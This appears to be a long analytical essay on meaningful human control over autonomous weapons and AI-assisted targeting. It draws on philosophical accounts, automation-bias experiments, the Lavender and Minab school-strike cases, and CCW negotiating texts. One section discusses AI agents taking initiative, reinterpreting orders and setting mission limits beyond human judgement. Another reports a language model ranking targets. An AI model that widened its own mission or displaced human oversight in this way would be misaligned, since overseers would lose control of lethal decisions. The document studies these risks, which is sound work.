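The person who releases a weapon often knows less about the target than the staff who chose it. Building on this fact, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that an army spreads control over the whole targeting process, so looking only at the final operator misses much of it. The Dutch government took a similar view, called the "wider loop", which holds that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack.

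Under this approach, an inquiry into case 4 would examine the staff who studied the traffic, the lawyer who reviewed the plan and the commander who approved a loitering munition instead of a drone with a pilot. It would ask whether any of them knew about the bus, which is a better question than whether the officer who pressed the button knew.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), object that planners can control only what they can foresee. Planning works for a bridge or a depot, which staff can find on a map and check, but it works badly for targets of opportunity, the only kind a truck-hunting munition looks for. After launch, the state still owes civilians a duty of care, but none of its people can do anything more to fulfil it. Spreading control over twenty people also creates the risk that each will assume someone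 else checked for civilian vehicles such as buses.

### Reasons and the machine

A philosophical theory of control has to explain what connects a person to a result they neither saw nor chose in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its explanation from the debate about free will. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control people need over their actions to be responsible for them, even if earlier causes explain everything they do. They answered that people need *guidance control*, which has two conditions. First, the mechanism that produces the action must respond to reasons, so that if there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and, in a broad enough range of cases, act on it. A man with a severe fear of open spaces does not meet this condition if he sees somebody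 in trouble in the street and knows he ought to help, but cannot leave the house. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, which it is not if it results from brainwashing. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin does own the result, because they chose to rely on the coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as part of the mechanism through which a person acts. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes *tracking*, which requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They explain it with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system would register children at the target if there were any, and would not if there were none. A system can have a good record without tracking. In one experiment a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs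 of huskies by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The ownership condition becomes *tracing*, which requires that what a weapon does lead back to at least one person who helped design or use it. That person must have been in a position to understand both what the weapon could do and that others might rightly blame them for what it did. In the same way, we trace a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash back to his decision to drink, even if he was incapable of steering by then. The condition is not met if the programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine, because no one person understands both things.

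The munition in case 4 fails the tracking condition. The officer wanted to destroy vehicles that served the enemy army, but the munition responded to a shape, and the bus kept the same shape after the soldiers got off. Whether the strike meets the tracing condition depends on the officer's training. An officer who had practised with the munition and knew that it confused buses with trucks would have understood the risk, but an officer who had only heard that it was "99 per cent accurate" and took this to mean that one mission in a hundred goes wrong would not have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can easily reach this understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon, including whether the enemy could take over its software and whether the staff could switch it off in time.

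### Limits on area and time

The ICRC starts from restrictions that a commander can write into an order. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable by design and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed requiring human supervision and limiting the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which armies use them. It would reject case 4 on several grounds, since the munition searches for a kind of vehicle that civilians also drive, over a wide area, for a long time and without human supervision.

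The expected number of wrong attacks rises with the area the munition searches and the time it spends searching. Suppose, using invented figures, that the munition meets 0.2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre in each hour of searching, and mistakes 1 per cent of them for military trucks. The expected number of wrong attacks is then 0.2 multiplied by the area in square kilometres, the time in hours and the error rate of 0.01.

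| Mission (invented figures) | Civilian vehicles met | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres for 6 hours | 120 | 1.2 | about 70% |
| 10 square kilometres for 1 hour | 2 | 0.02 | about 2% |

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent of one another and that the officer sends enough munitions to attack every match. A single munition destroys itself on its first target, so it can make only one mistake. The last column gives the chance of that mistake if no real truck turns up first. The officer had heard that the weapon was "99 per cent accurate". That means it makes a mistake on one vehicle in a hundred, and it will probably make at least one on the long mission. To make the long mission as safe as the short one by improving the sensor alone, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 6,000.

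But a smaller area also contains fewer trucks. Suppose the munitions meet 0.02 military trucks per square kilometre per hour and recognise them all. The long mission then destroys 12 trucks on average and the short one 0.2. Both make one wrong attack for every ten right ones, so shrinking the mission does not improve the ratio that matters for proportionality. The ratio does improve if the officer knows where the trucks are. If scouts have just seen five drive into the smaller area, the officer can expect five right attacks and 0.02 wrong ones. A tight limit is valuable mainly because it makes a mission pointless unless the officer has a reason to search that place at that hour.

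The calculation counts only misidentified shapes, so it leaves out the bus that stops being a military target when its soldiers get off. A short mission reduces that risk too, because the soldiers have less time to leave. The calculation also assumes a fixed error rate, although an enemy who learns how the munition identifies targets can raise it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call a weapon confined in this way "boxed autonomy" and think the box is rarely enough by itself. A newer version of the Harpy can loiter for up to nine hours, during which the enemy may move a radar from an empty field to somewhere near a school. They accept the box only where it is so tight that a human reliably chooses the target, as when an officer fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The British Brimstone missile, which can search a designated "kill box" for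 targets, seems borderline to them. An early version that worked only in this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

### Levels that vary with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that any one formula for human control could suit both a ship's gun and a drone over a town. They identify three roles for the human. The first is a "fail-safe actor", who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. Machines make mistakes that no soldier would, such as taking a school bus for an ostrich, so a person can catch some errors even if the machine errs less often. The second is an "accountability attractor", whose knowledge and intention make a criminal trial possible if an attack breaks the law. The third is a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes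 decisions about people's lives.

They adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey, the campaigner, to describe how much a person does:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it.
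5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after launch.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon, but states could agree on exceptions based on what the weapon attacks, where, and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for weapons that only defend against objects, which would allow the ship's gun in case 2. Level 3 might be acceptable for targets that staff have already chosen, where someone only has to confirm that nothing has changed, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Loitering, machine learning and swarming would be reasons to require a stricter level. Level 5 would be prohibited except in the very tight boxes.

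The munition in case 4 operates at level 5, attacks vehicles with people in them and loiters. Under this scheme it would have to send back pictures of several vehicles and let the officer choose. That would probably have saved the bus, if the officer had looked properly. But the munition would also need a radio link for the whole six hours. Armies often want autonomous munitions because the enemy jams such links, so the scheme would forbid the weapon in the conditions for which they buy it. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that restriction as a precaution, since nobody can yet predict how such weapons will behave on a crowded battlefield, but a government under attack might not accept it.

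### Can there be control with nobody there?

If a munition could tell buses from trucks, notice when soldiers got off, and hold its fire wherever a conscientious officer would, it would satisfy the tracking condition even with nobody watching. Supporters of the theory accept this. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, a study of self-driving cars, control depends less on a causal link between the controller and the machine than on how far the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. But one agent can reliably act as another would wish without being under the other's power, as when a grown son always does what his mother would have wanted.

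Tracing does require a person, but a single engineer who understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for it could be enough, even if that engineer had left the project years before the attack. That might not satisfy critics. Article 36 would still want a person to start each attack, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would want someone to make the decision about each life.

The best reply is that sensors cannot detect many of the relevant reasons. If the two governments sign a ceasefire in the third hour of the mission, every reason for the attack disappears, but a munition without a radio will keep searching for trucks to attack. To track this change, the weapon needs a link to someone who knows about the ceasefire. On a ten-minute mission the risk of this happening is small, so the theory permits a weapon that nobody can recall. This seems right, since armies accept that an artillery shell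 cannot be recalled.

### Whose reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the reasons a weapon responds to must be human and relevant. They may be the commander's, but also a designer's or a legislator's. In one of their examples, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway, for an unlawful attack that succeeds. They conclude that the weapon was under meaningful human control, because it did what the commander wanted and the commander was clearly to blame. Control is part of what makes someone guilty. But a treaty that required only this kind of control would not protect civilians from a commander who wants to kill them. The two authors agree that a weapon needs more than control to be acceptable.

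In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) examines three attempts to settle whose reasons count. The first would have the system respond only to good reasons, whatever its user wants. A self-driving car built this way might refuse to take a gambler to the casino with his child's college fund, which seems to be outside the car's proper role. The second would have designers specify in advance which moral considerations the system should handle. The third ranks reasons by how close they are to the act, so that the system follows the user's immediate wish unless it conflicts with a more general aim, such as safety. A munition built this way would follow an officer's wish to destroy a truck unless doing so would break the law.

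Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons sometimes don't determine what to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither need be better, and it would be silly to call them exactly equal. Similarly, two conscientious officers might disagree about whether attacking the ammunition trucks beside the clinic would be proportionate, and both be reasonable. A machine cannot track the balance of reasons where that balance doesn't determine an answer. Ranking reasons would solve this only if somebody could score each one on a common scale, which Raz's example puts in doubt.

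This matters little for current munitions, which do not weigh civilian lives at all, but it is an argument for keeping a person in the decision when weapons are more capable. Ruth Chang, another philosopher whom Kozlovski discusses, holds that when reasons leave a choice open, a person can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it. If she is right, the officer at the clinic does something that accurate tracking could not replace.

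### Too vague to enforce

UN researchers weighed the strengths and weaknesses of the phrase "meaningful human control" as early as 2014, in UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. In *Taming Killer Robots*, an American military paper, Cook recommends requiring meaningful human control but calls the present standard "useless, and potentially harmful" until somebody says what it means in practice. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of writing on medical AI, also found no consistent view of which conditions were essential. Tracing appeared in 17 of the records it covered and tracking in 12.

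Roff and Moyes say that "meaningful" was a placeholder from the start, and that governments still had to decide what kind of control they wanted. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the vague wording helped states with opposed views to keep talking. Legal rules can also work with vague terms. "Excessive" and "feasible" are vague, but courts can still recognise a massacre. However, a government could claim that almost any arrangement gives humans "meaningful" control, and there is no body of past judgments to test that claim against.

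Some of these accounts are much easier for an outsider to check than others. An inspector could find the area, hours and permitted targets in a mission order, and could learn from training records whether the officer had ever used the munition. But no document would show whether the munition tracked the relevant human reasons. A treaty would do better to set limits like the ICRC's, and to use tracking and tracing to explain what the limits are for and to guide the engineers who test the weapons.

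### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "control" with "command". In their view, "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and a human who micromanages them, and the concept will hold armies back as machines do more. Military doctrine already separates the two. Australian doctrine, which they draw on, associates command with responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, and control with seeing that subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armies also practise "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest.

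This fairly describes what the officer in case 4 did. The officer gave the munition a purpose and some limits and left it to carry out the task. The problem is that mission command works between people because a lieutenant understands why the commander wants the trucks destroyed, can see that a bus full of civilians does not serve that purpose, and will face a court martial for ignoring that. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command. Their complaint about micromanagement also applies more to the campaigners' standard of full awareness than to the other accounts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory already allows a commander to be far away and uninvolved in the details. The new word might still be useful if it reminded officers that they remain responsible when they delegate the details, but it is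 no clearer than "control" about how much they need to know before launch.

### When the software sets the limits

Every account so far assumes that a person sets the terms of the mission. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that AI agents will take over even this. Agents, as she uses the term, are systems built around a large language model that can plan, use other software, check the results and try again. She expects armies to use them to merge data from many sensors and to manage battles. There is little evidence that armies already do this. Anduril's Lattice software does this kind of work, for example, but nothing public shows that it relies on a language model. But the American defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 promises agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

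Four features make agents attractive for this work, but Davidovic thinks they also displace people. An agent takes the initiative, for instance by sending another drone to look again without asking anyone. It interprets orders and evidence, breaks a goal into smaller goals and reorders them as things change, and draws on its memory of earlier events. If the officer in case 4 typed "stop supplies reaching the front tonight", the agent might decide which roads were supply routes, choose the 100 square kilometres and the six hours, and launch the munition. It might recall that a certain bus had carried soldiers that morning, and give this more weight than any human analyst would.

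Davidovic proposes a minimum test that she thinks people with different ideas of control could share. Human judgement must be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome, one of the first things we would mention if someone asked why the munition hit that bus. In the original case 4, we would mention the officer's choice of area and target type. In the new version, we would mention the agent's reading of the traffic, and the officer's sentence would explain very little. She considers three objections. The first is that people designed and tested the agent beforehand, but she thinks their judgement is too far from the result to explain it. The second is that people could supervise the agent, but it would make so many decisions so quickly that they would need more AI to supervise it. The third is that a person still looks at the merged evidence and makes the final decision. Her main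 argument counts against this, because she holds that the merging and analysis of data often determine which target a strike hits.

Commanders have always relied on others to interpret orders and show initiative, and nobody thinks a general loses control by having a staff. Davidovic's argument therefore depends on a real difference between staff officers and language models, which is that officers are people who use human judgement and can answer for it. She is less convincing when she suggests that even written rules about when to consult a person would depend on the language model's interpretation. A rule such as "ask if you are unsure" would, but a boundary in the munition's own navigation software can stop it from striking outside ten square kilometres whatever the agent concludes. Inside that boundary, the agent would still decide which vehicles belonged to the enemy's supply line.

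## Does a person who approves a machine's target control the attack?

In case 3, an officer approves or rejects each target that software proposes. The software never fires, and officials often point to this when critics ask about AI in war. In spring 2026, after American forces used AI to help find thousands of targets in Iran, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

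We can know that an officer approved a target and still know little about how much control the officer had over the attack. Suppose the software lists a barracks that has become a school. If the officer would have approved it anyway, the approval made no difference to who died. If the officer would have noticed the change and could have removed the school from the list, the officer had some control over the attack.

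### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide it into errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a wrong target because the software proposed it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the software raised no alarm.

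Even a diligent officer can develop this bias. If the software is right 99 times in 100, an officer who checks every target will rarely find an error, and after a few hundred checks it takes discipline to keep looking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore weaken the human check, though the total number of mistakes may still fall. If the software is wrong about 10 per cent of its targets and the officer catches half of those errors, 5 per cent of targets are wrongly approved. If better software is wrong about 2 per cent and the officer catches none, only 2 per cent are wrongly approved, even though the human check has stopped working.

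Time pressure makes this worse because checking a target takes longer than accepting it. A heavy workload does too, since a longer list leaves less time for each target and tires the officer.

Even a diligent officer is unlikely to catch an error by checking the same records that caused it. Suppose, with invented figures, that software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrongly because they came from outdated records. Five people review the list in turn, and each catches 80 per cent of the errors that their information allows them to see. If each uses a separate source, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000, so they will almost certainly catch all 20. If all five consult the records that the software used, they will miss all 20, because every target matches those records, even though an organisation chart would show the same five reviewers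 in both cases.

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shows how an organisation can encourage people to rely on automation. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, some days later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to faults in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friend from foe. Those faults became deadly because the established practice was to default to the automated settings. The paper describes a chain of human and machine failures, so the deaths should not be blamed on a few credulous operators.

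### Experiments with aircraft pictures

Horowitz and Kahn also ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw the opinion of a supposed teammate, described as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The opinion was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answers after seeing it.

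People changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the adviser was an AI program, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Harder pictures raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. These effects are modest. The experiment shows who relies on a machine, but because changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, it does not clearly show who relies on it too much.

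In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. This time they counted mistakes, using only the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI program gave wrong advice, the public followed it in 18.2 per cent of rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and the cadets in 8.3 per cent (4.4 to 12.1), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested program as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

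The paper suggests that military training may explain the difference, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It is reasonable for someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart to take advice, and a statistical adjustment based on five practice rounds may not fully remove the effect of this gap in skill. The test was also much easier than war. The cadets had only a few bonus points at stake, no commander was waiting for a long list of targets, and they could check the advice against the picture, which an officer who sees only the software's summary cannot do.

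Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The figure is doubtful because the study counts everyone who did not change an answer as having rejected the advice. The cadets' total of 516 rounds nearly matches a count of every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44 per cent of them with an AI adviser), so the 45 per cent seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had an AI program that agreed with them.

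Evidence from other fields suggests that people who know their work are harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging, but a target officer may know the task and have a reason to get it right, as those experts did, and still lack the time or the information.

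### Twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a program that the Israeli army allegedly used in Gaza to mark suspected militants for assassination. According to Common Dreams, the reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had helped generate targets with AI. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. According to the report, they did this even though the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

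If this is accurate, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 mistakes, and one officer could approve it in under six hours. The 20-second check would catch a mistake only if the person marked was a woman. The officer would be in the loop for every strike, but the approvals would hardly depend on the facts that mattered, so the arrangement would fail the tracking condition.

The Israeli military (IDF) denied this to the *Guardian*, saying that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person was a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Fortune (2024) noted that Abraham's sources were unnamed and their accounts unverified. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the claim that officers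 had only seconds for each target was probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

The army and the officers agree that the army had a tool which combined intelligence about suspected militants, and that people made the final decisions. The 20-second reviews, the 10 per cent figure and the lack of real checks remain allegations. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what analysts must do, while the officers described what happened in practice. Records of how long each review took and how many names reviewers rejected could settle much of the dispute, but none are public.

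Kahn and colleagues' interpretation is not reassuring, though. If commanders knew that one name in ten was wrong and accepted that, they had control and used it to set a policy. People can condemn or defend that policy like any other decision about how many civilians may die.

### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total had reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American planners relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and many other sources in a single display. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for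 the strikes.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains what went wrong, based on accounts from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore entered Maven as a military facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

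Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to settle on the targets. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Relying on such a warning was an error of omission. Hegseth had also cut most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

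The evidence for these claims varies. Satellite images document the school's history. United Nations investigators attributed the strike to the United States and found that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon says the incident is still under investigation. The claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no reporting shows an AI system deciding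 on its own to attack the school.

Former military officials went further and blamed people alone. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they say that the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts built up over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. This mostly fits the investigators' account. People made the original mistake, and haste and misplaced trust in Maven removed the chances to catch it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. This kind of machine veto could have saved the hospital in Kunduz. It will help as long as reviewers do not treat a lack of warnings as clearance to strike.

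So every American statement about human decisions may be true of Minab. The site went through a process that normally involves analysts, lawyers and commanders, but the database record was wrong and the correction was somewhere else. The strike closely resembles the invented example of the five reviewers.

A raid in Syria in 2019 went wrong in a different way. American special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people in it. In the middle of a battle, it is easy to treat such a detection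 as evidence of hostility.

### What a real review needs

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments and the cases suggest four conditions that would make approval a more effective form of control.

The first is time. If a proper check took 30 minutes, an invented figure, the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran would need 500 hours of work, or 63 officers on eight-hour shifts. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which would need 19 to 32 officers. A large military can find that many people. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003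 invasion of Iraq. The army could have assigned some of the people this freed to checking. Planners can also review fixed sites such as the Minab compound weeks before a war.

The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use, which could be a fresh satellite image, a search of local websites or advice from a colleague who maps where civilians live and study. It helps if the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the machine's output, as the participants did in the aircraft experiments. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best designs for reducing automation bias make people verify the output for themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

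Third, the officer must be able to refuse. Formal permission to refuse means little if approval takes one click and refusal takes a written defence to a commander who wants more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armies currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. An officer in such an army who holds up one target in five will need protection. Kahn and colleagues add that if an army's own procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with senior officers, not with the psychology of the person at the screen.

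The fourth condition is a refusal rate that an outsider can audit. Let *e* be the share of the software's proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The refusal rate *r* is then

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Since the second part cannot be negative, *c* cannot exceed *r* divided by *e*. If the software is wrong about 10 per cent of its targets and reviewers refuse 1 per cent, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. An inspector could calculate this limit from *r* and *e* without seeing the software. But the army would have to investigate enough of its own strikes to know *e*, and Minab shows how slow that can be.

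A high refusal rate proves less, because a reviewer could meet a quota by rejecting targets at random. A better test would be to plant false targets in the list and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security managers test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Some planted targets should be ones that the main database wrongly confirms, such as a clinic still listed as a barracks. An army would have to make certain that a planted target the reviewers missed could never be sent to an aircraft, so the test is safer in an exercise than in a live operation.

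### When review does harm

People can also reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

When most of the software's proposals are sound, even a fairly good reviewer will wrongly refuse many targets. Suppose that 50 targets in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and that the reviewer catches half of those but also rejects a tenth of the good ones. The reviewer then refuses 25 wrong targets and 95 good ones, so about four refusals in five are mistakes. A commander who judged the reviewer a nuisance from the refusals alone would be ignoring the difference in harm between the two kinds of error. If the reviewer wrongly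 refuses a fixed building, somebody usually looks again the next day, but nobody can undo a strike on a wrongly approved target. When the target is a mobile launcher about to fire a missile at a city, however, a delay may lead to more deaths than the review would prevent.

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that speed displaces human judgement more than autonomy does. He wants engineers to slow these systems enough for people to reason and comply with the law. This suits case 3, where few targets on a list must be hit within the minute. It cannot work for the ship's gun in case 2. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, about as long as the cadets had to identify one aircraft. A sailor who had to approve each shot would do so either automatically or too late. And since the gun shoots only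 at missiles, the approval would protect hardly anyone.

The Patriot is a harder case. It also had to react quickly to missiles, but friendly aircraft were flying in the same sky. Taking more time over each engagement might have saved the three airmen, but it might also have let a real missile through. For a weapon like this, the most important human decision comes earlier, when a commander chooses where and when to let it fire automatically, and whether to allow that at all while friendly aircraft are near.

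## What have governments agreed that human control means?

A commander who decides where and when a Patriot battery may fire by itself has some control over it, although nobody approves each shot. Governments disagree about whether this is enough control. The Group of Governmental Experts drafts proposals on autonomous weapons for the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 5 September 2026 it adopted a report that calls for "control and human judgment" over these weapons. The group's draft from nine months earlier had called for "human judgement and control". Delegates argued about the word order because "human" may no longer describe "control" in the newer version.

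The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. Every phrase in the report had to be acceptable both to governments that want a treaty and to those that want no new rules.

### From "interaction" to "control"

In 2019 the Group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reprinted in its yearbook. Under these principles people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot pass accountability to a machine. But the principles do not require human control over a weapon. They call for "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that its use complies with the law. The word "control" appears only in the military phrase "command and control". An engineer who tested the munition in case 4 three years before it hit the bus would have interacted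 with it in this sense.

The American standard refers to human judgment instead of human control. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, designers must build them so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012, and the 2023 version kept it. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, American diplomats wrote that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, and that the right level can differ even between the functions of one weapon. They also argued that a person can exercise judgment over the use of force without manually controlling the weapon. The distinction has some merit, because an officer who spends 20 seconds approving each target on a list is involved in every strike but uses very little judgment.

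The Pentagon itself decides what "appropriate" means when it applies the directive. Still, the directive has one advantage over the Geneva texts. It requires senior officials to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, so somebody has to defend the chosen level of judgment to somebody else. The White House's 2026 review may change the wording.

Belgium reminded the Group in September 2026 that it and many other delegations had started from "meaningful human control", and that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed even the compromise. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, Russia argued in 2025 that the term had no general relation to international law and that each state could interpret it differently.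 The United States objected that the law of war contains no such requirement and that combining judgment and control in one standard would leave even more room for different readings.

### The December 2025 draft

The Group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), takes its name from the initials of the Group and of "lethal autonomous weapons systems". It records wording on which the Group had provisionally found consensus, with the usual condition that nobody had agreed to anything until everybody had agreed to everything. According to this draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with the law. States should provide it through measures that include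 the following:

- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and has due regard for ethical considerations;
- making sure that users can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention;
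- making sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself;
- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures resemble the limits that the ICRC recommends, but they set no numerical limits. The officer in case 4 limited the munition to 100 square kilometres and six hours, and could say that this satisfied the draft. The fourth measure would not have helped much either, because a self-destruct mechanism satisfies it. The munition needs no radio link, so nobody could recall it after a ceasefire. The third measure is stricter and would stop the munition from widening its own search area when it found no trucks, which is the kind of initiative that Davidovic expects from AI agents.

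Under the draft's section on responsibility, states and individuals remain accountable for their decisions, and states should provide training and understandable controls. The word "dignity" does not appear in the draft. The closest it comes is a reference to ethical considerations and a restatement of the Martens Clause.

### Can a machine do the controlling?

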